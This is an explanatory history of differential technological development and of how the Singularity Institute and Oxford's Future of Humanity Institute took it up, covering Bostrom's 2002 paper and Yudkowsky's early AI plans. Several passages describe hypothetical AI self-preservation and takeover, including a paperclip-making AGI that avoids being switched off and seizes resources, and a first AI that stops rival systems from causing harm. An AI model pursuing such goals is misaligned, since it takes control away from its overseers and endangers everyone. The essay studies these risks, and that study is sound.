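# Differential technological development as the research strategy of the Singularity Institute

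## The two institutes and the problem they shared

Differential technological development is the principle that people should slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2002. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American charity renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013, adopted it as a research strategy, planning to solve the theory of safe AI before anyone built a general AI. Bostrom meanwhile ran the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. The two organisations shared a concern about the safety of AI, a circle of authors and, later, a major funder.

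### The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty years old, founded the Institute in July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Yudkowsky is a self-taught AI theorist who never attended college. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, his interviewer wrote that his prose had an autodidact's arrogance, and that this was part of his charm. The founders originally wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky realised during the next three years that such a machine might not share human values.

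The Singularity Institute was small. Its *Strategic Plan* (2011) described it as the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The institute wanted a line of credit to cover payroll during recurring cash shortages, and planned to hire two more full-time researchers if fundraising grew by $500,000. It still reached a large audience. The annual Singularity Summit drew about 1,000 people, and LessWrong, the community blog on rationality that Yudkowsky had set up in 2009, had over 100,000 visitors a month.

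When Singularity University, a separate organisation, bought the Summit in December 2012, the Institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. MIRI (2013) added that it chose such a bland name partly because researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or partisan. The mission stayed the same, but the staff would now do little besides research.

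Four more people recur in the story. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director from that November until 2015. Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Institute, wrote the 2012 restatement of Bostrom's principle with Muehlhauser and helped to found the Center for Applied Rationality, which took over the Institute's rationality teaching. Carl Shulman, a research fellow, worked on how an intelligence explosion might come about and how it would affect arms control. Holden Karnofsky, an outsider who had co-founded the donor advisory organization GiveWell, published a long critique of the Institute in May 2012. He later helped to found Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that became FHI's most important source of money and gave MIRI $7.7 million in 2020.

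### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom, who was born in Sweden and had studied physics and computational neuroscience as well as philosophy, opened FHI in 2005 with three years of funding from the futurist James Martin. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024), one of the early researchers, recalls that the institute had three salaried researchers besides the director, and that they sometimes had to write about less relevant subjects to pay the bills.

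At first, FHI studied AI alongside global catastrophes and the ethics of human enhancement. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity dies out early or permanently loses its potential. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), which drew donors' attention, and the staff grew to around forty. In 2020 Oxford's philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy, though he concedes that FHI had neglected university politics. He also lists differential technological development among the concepts FHI invented, but the paper he cites for it dates from 2002, before FHI existed, when Bostrom was a lecturer at Yale.

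The institutes in Oxford and California shared people and publications. Yudkowsky contributed to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 volume that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, and spoke at FHI's conference on the same subject that year. The economist Robin Hanson started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2006 with FHI's support, and the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists Bostrom, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Shulman among the blog's first contributors. LessWrong grew out of that blog, with FHI as a sponsor. Shulman went from his fellowship at the Singularity Institute to a research associateship at FHI, according to the EA Forum's *Carl Shulman*. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a joint paper with Yudkowsky on the ethics of AI and another with Shulman on how hard AI is to build. Muehlhauser and Bostrom's *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) used the Singularity Institute's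 own term in an article for general readers. These ties were good for the work, but they also mean that agreement between the two institutes should not be counted as two independent opinions.

### The machine with the wrong goal

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Both institutes feared a competent AGI with the wrong goal.

Suppose the owner of a factory gives an AGI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The owner wants a well-run factory, but the goal has no upper limit and puts no weight on anything except paperclips. A weak system with this goal would order wire and schedule the machines, which would please the owner. A system much more capable than its owner would work out that it can make more paperclips if it has more metal, energy and factories, and fewer if somebody switches it off. It would have no reason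 to stop, and if it carried out its plan to the end, it would turn most of the available matter into paperclips.

In an essay for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky drew on David Hume to argue that a mind could be very intelligent and still not find paperclips a silly goal. If a mind prefers one outcome to another, that preference entered its program at some point, and one can imagine a slightly different program with the preference reversed there. The existence of one mind that rejects paperclips is therefore no assurance that the next one will.

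Instead of the paperclip maker, the Singularity Institute wanted what it called Friendly AI, a very capable AI whose goals are, and stay, good for humanity. Keeping the goals good is much of the difficulty, since an AI that can rewrite its own program might damage its goals in the process. The problem also extends beyond odd goals like paperclips. According to Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that all advanced goal-driven systems will show certain basic drives unless their designers explicitly counteract them. More resources and continued operation help with almost any goal.

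An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability that occurs when AI systems improve themselves or design their successors. The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for it in the 1960s. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such work "could design even better machines", which could design better ones again. For the Singularity Institute, this meant that the theory had to be ready before the explosion began. If a system goes from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability in a few months, its makers have little time to notice that they gave it the wrong goal, and by the time they do they may be unable to change it.

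In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth rates that the hypothesis assumes. He notes that even if machine intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Most advocates of the hypothesis expect much faster growth. In the model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, growth is hyperbolic, which means that the curve reaches infinity in a finite time. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Hyperbolic curves have a poor record as forecasts. In a famous 1960 model of the world's population, the curve reached infinity in 2026.

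Thorstad's other main point is that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, from 1971 to 2014, but their research became eighteen times less productive, so they needed vastly more labour and money. The example can also be read as support for the opposite view, since growing inputs kept the doubling going for four decades, and an AI that does AI research is itself a growing supply of research labour. The question is whether that supply would grow faster than the remaining problems get harder, and neither Good's argument nor the history of chips settles this.

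The Institute's strategy can still hold if growth is much slower than Bostrom's curve. An AGI with a badly specified goal is dangerous even if it takes ten years to outgrow its makers. But slow growth lets the makers see things go wrong on a small scale and correct them, which makes working out the theory long in advance less valuable.

### What a small charity can do

Even if AGI with the wrong goals would be very dangerous, a ban would have been hard to achieve in the 2000s. AI research needed little beyond computers and clever people, each step towards AGI was likely to be useful and profitable itself, and any country or company that held back would leave the work to others. There was also no appetite for a ban. Sandberg recalls that in FHI's early days, most mainstream thinkers did not see AI as progressing very fast. A charity with a handful of researchers had roughly four options, and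 the Singularity Institute pursued all of them at one time or another.

The Institute could try to build the first AGI itself and make it Friendly, which was its original plan. If an intelligence explosion gives the first AGI an unassailable lead, then whoever builds it chooses the goals that matter, and that AGI might keep later, worse systems from doing harm. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". One objection is that a charity that has trouble making payroll will not beat the world's technology companies. Another is that if the Institute became a serious contender, it would make the race tighter. Bostrom and Shulman modelled such races with Stuart Armstrong, a colleague at FHI, and concluded that when the winner takes everything,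 competitors may come to favour speed over caution.

Slowing everyone down would remove the need to race, if it worked. It would take governments, or all the leading developers acting together, because a partial slowdown mostly restrains those careful enough to join. It would also delay any good AGI would do. MIRI now calls for a stop to AI development until someone solves the alignment problem, which is how to give AI goals that fit with human values.

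Speeding up protective work requires much less cooperation from the rest of the world than slowing dangerous work. The Institute needs nobody's permission, a few good mathematicians might make a real difference, and the work is worth doing even if nothing delays AGI. The Institute took this approach for most of its history, and Bostrom's principle combines it with slowing dangerous work. The approach rests on the large assumptions that someone can work out how to make an AGI safe before knowing what it will look like, and that its eventual builders will use the result. Protective work could also bring the danger closer, because an insight into making a mind reliable may be partly an insight into making a mind.

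Finally, the charity can try to persuade the people in a position to build an AGI. There are only so many of them at any given time, and if they took the danger seriously they might go more slowly or adopt whatever safety theory existed. The two institutes had access to some of these people early on. Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was newly founded, gave a talk at FHI's first AI conference in January 2011, where Bostrom's draft of *Superintelligence* circulated among the participants. But a warning about the most powerful technology in history also advertises it, and competition may keep even a sincerely worried lab director from slowing down.

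In practice, organizations combine these answers. Under its 2013 mission statement, MIRI does research, raises awareness, advises researchers and leaders, and will "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". These answers conflict, though. A group trying to build AGI is in a weak position to ask everyone else to stop. Publishing safety theory for builders to use also means the group cannot choose which builders read it.

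## Bostrom states the principle, 2001–2002

Bostrom worked out his principle among people who worried about nanotechnology, to whom the question of whether to stop a dangerous technology or prepare for it was familiar. They imagined that molecular nanotechnology would build objects atom by atom, using machines the size of bacteria that could also copy themselves. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea, warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that such machines could outcompete real bacteria and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He wrote that they might be impossible to stop, at least if nobody had prepared. He thought advanced AI could also displace humanity unless people prepared for it.

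### The nanotechnologists' version

Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute when the book came out. According to its publication *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, the institute was meant to advance the book's theme of how to get the benefits of such technologies while avoiding accidents and misuse.

In 1991 Drexler and two co-authors set out a plan in *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter of their book *Unbounding the Future*. Researchers would experiment freely inside microscopic sealed laboratories that released only information. The public would get only approved products, which could not copy themselves. The three expected that someone would eventually get around the rules and build new weapons. They therefore saw the chief purpose of regulation as "to buy time" for protective systems, which they thought harder to build than anything else in the book. The chapter contains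 most of Bostrom's principle, though not its name. Bostrom extended it from one technology to all of them and asked which of several technologies should come first.

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. As Dixon (2000) summarised it in *A Warning from Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems*, he raised the more drastic possibility of voluntarily giving up research in these areas, which Joy called relinquishment. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the developments were inevitable, and argued for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, the philosopher Max More doubted that anyone could hold back every company, government and hidden group, since the world had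 failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons technology, which is relatively easy to detect.

Foresight's members argued about this in Palo Alto that May. The topics in the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) include whether to embrace or relinquish technologies, and whether a ban on nanoweapons would only endanger the countries that honoured it. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, led a session on countermeasures. According to the session's notes, the research should continue because countermeasures would need long preparation and would themselves rely on nanotechnology. Bostrom was scheduled to help lead the session on robotics, and John Grigg (2000), who forwarded the announcement to a mailing list, expected Yudkowsky to attend.

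Bostrom presented his own answer at the next spring's gathering, on 20–22 April 2001, in a talk titled *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* after his four classes of existential disaster. The Singularity Institute also ran a session that weekend, according to the Foresight Institute's programme (2001). Bostrom later thanked the audience of a "SIG meeting" (special interest group) there. The only such groups on the programme are the Singularity Institute's and one called SingularityWatch, and nothing in it links his talk to either. Bostrom (2001) put a draft online in May, signed from Yale, and the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the paper in March 2002.

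### Whose idea it was

Bostrom was in Yale's philosophy department when his paper appeared, according to a note in its 2008 entry in Oxford's own repository. People easily mistake the principle for an Oxford idea because he spent most of his career there, and the copy of the paper on his website gives Oxford as his affiliation. Oxford's FHI later took up the idea, and Drexler eventually became a senior research fellow there, according to the EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*.

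The paper also connects the principle with the Singularity Institute from the start. Bostrom thanks thirteen people by name for comments, including Brian Atkins, one of the Institute's founders, and thanks Joy for discussions. He also refers readers to Yudkowsky's *Friendly AI 0.9* for more on badly programmed superintelligence. The thanks to Atkins show that someone at the Institute knew the paper before it came out, but they are weak evidence about who thought of what, and nothing suggests that Atkins supplied the principle. Bostrom coined the term and stated the general principle, drawing on an argument that Californian nanotechnologists had been making for a decade, and the Institute was part of that conversation. The usual account, that a Californian charity borrowed an idea from Oxford, is therefore wrong about the place and probably about who influenced whom.

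### Why a ban may not be enough

Bostrom (2002), *Existential Risks*, states the principle in one short section, 9.4. Bostrom starts by claiming that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, preventing it is probably impossible. He limits this to "today's world", with its many independent powers and patchy surveillance, and to technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. Nuclear weapons need both, so they are a poor guide to what people could do about nanotechnology or, one might add, software.

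His next premise is that a single breach of a ban matters far more for some technologies than for others. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals solves most of the problem if most of the world obeys it, because the few factories that go on making them do only a little damage. But a self-replicating machine released once might destroy everything. If a hundred laboratories could build one, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the ban in any year, compliance would be superb by the standards of environmental law. Yet the chance of at least one breach would be about 10 per cent in the first year and 63 per cent over ten years.

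Bostrom then observes that people have some power over how fast technologies develop, and potentially over the order in which they arrive. He concludes that they should use this power to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. He says little to support the claim that people have this power, and concedes that its truth depends on who "we" are. A government can redirect a research budget, while a charity with a few employees can at best hope to make a neglected protective field grow.

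People can delay a technology even if they cannot prevent it. A ban that fails after fifteen years still provides fifteen years of delay, which is useful if somebody spends them building a defence. Bostrom's argument is therefore a reason to reject bans as a permanent solution, but not as a way to delay a technology. The physicist Michael Nielsen still thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Nielsen compares them to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but are well worth having. He also doubts that a technology's commercial potential is fixed. Opposition did not stop nuclear power overall, but he thinks it plausible that it stopped or long delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop, even though no law directly banned them.

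The preceding section, 9.3, contains a partial answer to Nielsen and is much more aggressive than anything in 9.4. Bostrom imagines that a leading laboratory has built an assembler, a device that can make almost any structure atom by atom. Designs for destructive replicators are already on the internet, other laboratories are close behind, and a defence is much harder to build. He wants states to restrict and monitor the use of assemblers until countermeasures are in place. If a country refuses to join, the others should first try to persuade it, then put pressure on it, and finally threaten or use force. In this extreme case they may strike first and override its sovereignty, though they should use no more force than they need and might owe its people compensation.

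Differential development is one of several remedies in the paper. Bostrom also calls for more research on existential risks and a framework for international action. Preemptive force serves the same purpose as the milder measures, since it holds the dangerous technology back until the defence is ready. But Bostrom also worries that nanotechnology would give rival states a strong incentive to strike first, and a doctrine that lets a powerful state attack because of what another country's laboratories are about to do could add to that incentive. The attacker would also have to act on a forecast, before any disaster had shown it to be right.

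### Putting defence ahead of attack

Bostrom's main example is the period of vulnerability between the first dangerous replicators and a working defence against them. If the replicators are ten years away and the defence is twenty, the world will be exposed for ten years. Delaying the replicators by a year or finishing the defence a year sooner would each shorten this period by a year. A group that cannot delay the replicators can still work on the defence. The order of development matters most before the technology spreads because, as Bostrom notes, it is extremely hard to take back once many parties have it.

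The length of the exposed period was disputed. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, which Bostrom cites, Robert Freitas calculated how fast replicators could consume the living world. Replicators would give off waste heat, and faster ones would run hotter and be easier to detect. Those slow enough to raise global temperatures by only about 4°C would need about twenty months. Freitas found that vigilant monitoring would give early warning in every scenario he examined. But a warning helps only if somebody has a defence to deploy, so his result makes advance preparation look more valuable.

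For biotechnology, Bostrom wants to promote vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons and the means of spreading them. The lists are sensible, but his paper also describes a project that would have been hard to place on either, because a funder would have seen it beforehand as pest control. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half the vaccinated ones. They published the work, and scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier.

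Bostrom counts advances that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, though they may be good for other reasons, such as protection against natural hazards. He makes an exception for advances by "countries we identify as responsible", which are welcome because they increase "our technological superiority over our potential enemies". This makes the same discovery good or neutral depending on who makes it, and any government could draw up its own list of responsible countries and put itself first. If each government then speeds up general technology for the sake of safety, each may end up no stronger relative to the others. The passage also fits poorly with the paper's next section, where Bostrom recommends a gradual move away from national strength and towards an international security system.

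### Superintelligence, the sooner the better

Bostrom names superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human, as a technology especially worth promoting, and he wants it developed early. This may surprise readers who know his later warnings about AI. The Singularity Institute also wanted AI soon in those years.

Bostrom recognised the danger of superintelligence. The same paper describes one that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. But he expected humanity to face this danger at some point "no matter what", so he did not count it as a reason for delay. Developing superintelligence earlier could reduce the number of other dangers people would have to face without its help. It could advise on policy and speed up nanotechnology so much that the gap between dangerous replicators and a defence would be short.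 Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. On this argument, superintelligence should come first. His risk estimates also support this order. In his rough ranking of sudden extinction scenarios by likelihood, deliberate misuse of nanotechnology is first and badly programmed superintelligence is fourth.

Nielsen objects to the step about the shorter gap. He writes that if a superintelligence helps attackers more than defenders, it simply makes things worse. That is possible, but it does not follow from the unequal help alone. In the earlier example, the replicators are ten years away and the defence is twenty. If a superintelligence speeds up work on the replicators twentyfold and work on the defence tenfold, the replicators arrive after six months and the defence after two years, so the world is exposed for eighteen months instead of ten years. In this example the gap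 shrinks whenever work on the defence goes at least twice as fast, however much the attackers gain. Nielsen would still be right if those eighteen months were far more dangerous than the ten years, for instance because many more people had the weapons.

A more serious weakness is the step from "we must face this danger eventually" to "we may as well face it now". Suppose superintelligence and nanotechnology each carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. If nanotechnology comes first and does nothing for AI safety, humanity has a 64 per cent chance of surviving both (0.8 × 0.8). If superintelligence comes first and cuts the risk from nanotechnology to 5 per cent, the chance is 76 per cent (0.8 × 0.95), and Bostrom's order is clearly better. But if the extra years before a later superintelligence let researchers work out how to give it safe goals, and its risk falls to 5 per cent, then nanotechnology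 first also gives 76 per cent. With a little more progress on safety, it would be better to develop nanotechnology first.

The principle alone does not determine whether to slow or hasten superintelligence, which is both a dangerous technology and a protection against other dangers. That choice also requires estimates of how large each risk is, how much a superintelligence would reduce the other risks, and how fast the theory of safe AI would improve with time. People who accept section 9.4 can therefore disagree about whether AI should come soon. Bostrom returned to the question in *Superintelligence* (2014).

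Bostrom already allowed one exception in 2002. An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a detailed copy of a human brain running as software, and it is another possible route to superintelligence. A successful copy would keep the original person's values, so its makers would not have to write goals from scratch. Nanotechnology would make uploading much easier. If it matters that superintelligence comes by this route, getting nanotechnology first would reduce the risk from AI, which weakens the case for developing superintelligence first. Bostrom leaves open whether it matters, with good reason, since one of the disasters in the paper is a single upload that improves itself faster than anyone can follow and remakes the world according to its own selfish preferences.

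### What counts as protective

Superintelligence is an extreme case of a general difficulty with the definition. Nielsen suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence differential technological development, and wonders how much such labels depend on what people are worried about at the time. People talked more about nanotechnology in 2002 and more about AI by 2024. Nielsen's view has moved somewhat back towards Bostrom's, because he now finds it at least plausible that using superintelligence for protective work will be essential.

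He finds the same problem with technologies that look simpler. A shield against nuclear missiles is defensive, but a country that has one might be more willing to attack first because it has less fear of retaliation. The ability to strike back after a nuclear attack can destroy a country, though its purpose is to deter the first attack. Even vaccines can help an attacker who withholds them from the other side. Nielsen reports that well-informed people often deny that such cases are ambiguous and then give opposite answers. Some told him that brain-computer interfaces were obviously defensive because they would help people keep up with AI. Others said they were obviously offensive because companies or governments could use them to control people.

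Nielsen and Bostrom apply the same principle to surveillance but reach different conclusions because they make different forecasts about governments. Bostrom lists surveillance with intelligence augmentation and information technology among the things to pursue "as vigorously as possible", partly because it would make regulation easier to enforce. He admits in a note that dictators could use it too, and hopes that citizens will also be able to watch the agencies that watch them. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

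In 2002 Bostrom wrote of slowing the "implementation" of dangerous technologies, but in a 2019 paper, which Nielsen quotes, he wrote of slowing their "development". The difference is large for AI, because a company that trains a dangerous system but never releases it has developed the technology without implementing it, and may have done nothing wrong under the earlier wording. The definition also has no time limit, so a technology that protects people for ten years and endangers them afterwards could count as either protective or dangerous.

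Nielsen still considers the distinction meaningful. Flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft clearly reduce risk, and people can often tell whether a technology already in use is protective. But Bostrom meant the principle for technologies that do not exist yet, where mistakes are most likely and the evidence is weakest. Nielsen recommends that people keep re-examining whether a line of work is protective, using independent assessments from different sources. He also notes that the whole approach assumes the solution to the problems of technology is more technology, which shifts power towards the people who build it.

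Bostrom later broadened his definition of "technology". The EA Forum's *Differential progress* quotes a 2009 essay in which he includes methods, techniques and principles for designing institutions, and the 2019 paper, which adds scientific ideas, ideologies and concepts. Under this broader definition, both a mathematical theory of safe AI and the belief that AI is dangerous count as technologies.

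## How the Singularity Institute came to put safety theory first, 2000–2011

The Singularity Institute began as part of a plan to build an AI quickly. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) explained how a small group of programmers and donors could bring about the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. They would build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence gained from each redesign to make the next. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005. The plan called for a nonprofit, which he thought would need about $100,000 to get started and $300,000 to be sure of surviving for three years.

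### Racing nanotechnology

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world if nobody intervened. He thought nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that made nuclear war unlikely, and that the new weapons would lack them. A mind much smarter than any human might prevent the catastrophe, but only if it arrived before the weapons did.

To judge which technologies could win this race, he estimated when each would arrive if work continued at its current pace without help from other breakthroughs. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. He ruled out uploading because it was thirty years behind nanotechnology and hard to speed up, but he thought that money and effort could fairly easily accelerate AI, which was only ten years behind.

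Yudkowsky called this way of choosing between futures "navigation". For each possible action, one multiplies the probability of each future by its value and adds up the results. In his example, one action gives a 30 per cent chance of nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of the Singularity. Another lowers these chances to 20 and 45 per cent. The second action reduces the chance of war by ten percentage points and the chance of the Singularity by five, so it is better if the war would be more than half as bad as the Singularity would be good. Yudkowsky admitted that he had never done this arithmetic for a real decision and instead used rules of thumb, the first of which was not to lose permanently.

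He thought extinction was the likely alternative to AI, so almost any AI looked better to him than none. He wrote that people could not afford to be "picky, at all" about the kind of Singularity they got, and he had little to say about what the AI should want. He dreaded that a nervous board of directors would interfere with the design at the last minute and demand unworkable rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He wanted to leave the decision to whoever understood the AI best, because he thought that person was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal". He also doubted that it made much difference whether a grown-up mind had started out as a baby human or a baby AI, which gave him little reason to worry about an AI that only wanted to make paperclips.

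The rest of the plan was meant to speed up AI development. Yudkowsky wanted open-source AI tools that would make software cheaper to write, so that companies would adopt them and a whole industry would help develop the AI. He wanted Moore's law to continue, and hoped to encourage programs that used huge amounts of computing power so that manufacturers would build bigger machines. He thought the project should be ready to move to Australia or even China if governments tried to regulate it. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Institute's early projects included Flare, a programming language meant to help build a superhuman AI.

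The plan distinguished between good and bad progress in AI, but on economic grounds. Yudkowsky wanted to speed up applications that would help the economy adjust, such as AI for education, and to avoid speeding up those that would cause mass unemployment. He also planned for what to do in case nanotechnology came before AI. He thought the best response would be to have a seed AI already designed, which could make up for its crude design with the enormous computing power that nanotechnology would bring. Within a few years he would regard that combination as one of the worst ways to build an AI.

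### Friendly AI joins the plan

Much of the plan was obsolete by April 2001, as Yudkowsky explained in a note he added at the top. He still meant to build the seed AI, but he now thought a private team could do it without an industry behind it, and he no longer meant to develop it in the open.

Two months later, on 15 June, he published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a nearly book-length work on the goals such an AI should have. He argued that success or failure in making an AI Friendly could have arbitrarily large consequences, and that designers should assume they could not control the AI by force. This was a large change from the plan, though he still expected the problem to be manageable. He thought that if the programmers wrote an unconscious prejudice into the source code, the AI would mature, find the mistake and remove it.

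Yudkowsky also designed a brake for an AI that improved itself while its programmers were away. After 50,000 unchecked improvements, the AI would stop trying to improve itself and call the programmers. If it reached 51,000 anyway, it would put itself into stasis until they arrived. The design works only if the AI wants to keep the brake. Yudkowsky accepted this because he thought that once an AI stopped wanting to be Friendly, its programmers had already failed.

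He expected the Friendly part of the work to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest. A team that needed ten years to build a careless AI would therefore need at most eleven to build a Friendly one. Differences in talent and funding would matter more than the extra year, so a careful project could still win without slowing down the others. This estimate is the main reason he could worry about the AI's goals in 2001 and still want AI soon. If the theory of Friendliness instead took thirty years and the rest of the AI took ten, any speedup of AI would make things worse.

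Yudkowsky still wanted Friendly AI before nanotechnology, as in the plan, but now he gave much the same reason as Bostrom. He believed that AI was safer than nanotechnology but called this "logically beside the point", because he thought the order should depend on which technology would help more with the dangers of the other. A Friendly AI employed in a nanotechnology laboratory could work eagerly on defences and refuse to work on weapons.

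Yudkowsky cites Bostrom's paper on existential risks, which was already online in draft, and uses its ranking of disasters to warn against panic. Suppose one plan has a 5 per cent chance of avoiding every existential risk but otherwise carries a 90 per cent risk of extinction. Another plan carries a fixed 20 per cent risk. The first may be more attractive because it offers some hope of complete safety, but its overall risk is 85.5 per cent.

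He also thought that waiting would make AI more dangerous, because computers were getting faster. With more computing power, people need less insight to build an AI, but just as much to make it Friendly. At first only brilliant researchers could build one, and he hoped that they could also handle its goals. Later any good programmer might do it, and eventually somebody might do it by accident. He therefore thought it best to create Friendly AI soon after computers first became powerful enough. This argument assumes that people who are brilliant at AI will also care about safety, and five years later Yudkowsky complained that the field was hardly thinking about it.

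### Selective support

Yudkowsky then considered three policies, and marked regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus.

Yudkowsky argued against regulation on the grounds that legislators would adopt whatever sounded safest, probably something like Asimov's laws, and that nobody could enforce the rules that would help. An inspector can check that a self-replicating device encrypts its blueprint, as the Foresight Institute's guidelines recommended, but no court can check whether an AI's programmers have been honest with themselves about what they were teaching it. He compared such a law to one that requires programmers to write modular code, meaning code made of cleanly separated parts. Programmers who understand the idea will do it anyway, and the others will write code that only looks modular.

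Joy's proposal to relinquish the technology seemed even less realistic to him. It required all of humanity to cooperate, and he suggested that anyone who hoped to stop computing worldwide should first try to get rid of nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses. If only some countries gave up AI, the others would develop it, and he expected them to care less about Friendliness. He considered whether a ban might at least delay AI, but thought a few years' delay would be worthwhile only if it made up for letting a country or group that ignored the ban develop AI first.

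The remaining strategy was selective support, which was to "pick the technology you like, then try to accelerate it". Each new supporter of a research project helps a little straight away, whereas a campaign for a law achieves little until it has enough political power to pass the law. Yudkowsky described selective support as essentially what the Institute was already doing. It had its own Friendly AI project, tried to persuade other projects to make their AIs Friendly, and spread the theory as widely as it could.

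Bostrom's principle calls for slowing dangerous technologies as well as speeding up protective ones, and selective support covers only the speeding up. In 2001 the Institute could still leave out the slowing fairly easily, because the protective technology it had in mind was itself an AI, and it wanted that AI soon.

### What a few people can do

Yudkowsky returned to the question of policy in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), his chapter for the book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom edited with Ćirković. He had a draft ready in August 2006, and Oxford University Press published the book in 2008. By then he considered Friendly AI an extremely difficult technical challenge that somebody would have to solve before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard.

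Yudkowsky divided strategies for reducing risk into three kinds, according to how many people must cooperate. A local strategy needs only enough talent and money in one place for a particular task. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group, such as a country's voters or the world's governments, but can tolerate some refusals. A unanimous strategy fails if even a small group refuses. He noted that a hundred million dollars is hard to raise, but far easier to get than worldwide political change. A majoritarian strategy takes decades and a good deal of luck, and history books make such campaigns look easier than they are because they leave out most of the movements that failed.

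For technology, this means that a few people can speed up something desirable, but slowing something dangerous takes a majority, and stopping it usually takes everybody. Yudkowsky therefore advised people to ask how much power they had to speed up or slow each technology, and then to choose the best order within those limits. Bostrom's version of the principle was rather vague about who "we" were. Yudkowsky answered that a small group should mostly try to speed things up.

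He applied the same reasoning to human intelligence enhancement. He wrote that he had considered both enhancement and AI at the start of his career, and had chosen AI mainly because he did not expect enhancement to arrive in time to matter. Smarter humans would make Friendly AI easier, but he thought that enlarging a human mind into a superhuman one was like enlarging a bird into a Boeing 747, and that it would be easier to build the aeroplane. He would have been pleased if enhanced humans had solved the problem first, but he advised anyone who hoped for this to speed up enhancement, because it would be difficult to convince him to slow down.

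AI might not allow a local strategy. Yudkowsky thought that this depended on facts about AI that nobody could change by voting. If AIs improve slowly and a bad one can do only limited damage, a majoritarian strategy is enough, because only most AIs need to be Friendly. Laws could require researchers to publish their safety methods and could punish those whose AIs cause harm. But if one unfriendly AI can destroy everything and the Friendly ones cannot stop it, AI is like Bostrom's self-replicating machines, and humanity will sooner or later be unlucky.

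Yudkowsky thought it most likely that the first AI to pass some threshold would improve so fast that it could determine what happened afterwards. A small group could then solve the problem for everyone if it succeeded at the first attempt. He planned for this case partly because wrongly expecting slow improvement would be worse than wrongly expecting fast improvement. A demanding safety theory would still be useful if AI improved slowly, and there would be time to spread it. But people who relied on gradual correction would have no second chance if the first AI became far more capable within a week.

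This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the Institute's task was less local than it implies. A few people can write a theory, but they cannot make the builders of an AGI use it. Unless the Institute built the first AGI itself, it had to persuade whoever was going to, and if several projects were at a similar stage, it had to persuade all of them. Adoption might then require a unanimous strategy, the kind Yudkowsky considered hopeless.

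The local strategy also has a political drawback, because it works by giving the first AI the power to prevent later ones from doing harm. In 2001 Yudkowsky had imagined such an AI as an operating system for the whole Solar System, leaving people free to do as they liked unless they tried to harm others. He argued that a Friendly AI, not its makers, would decide whether to take this role, based on its values and the facts. But its makers would still have written the starting point for everyone else, without the agreement of anyone outside the project.

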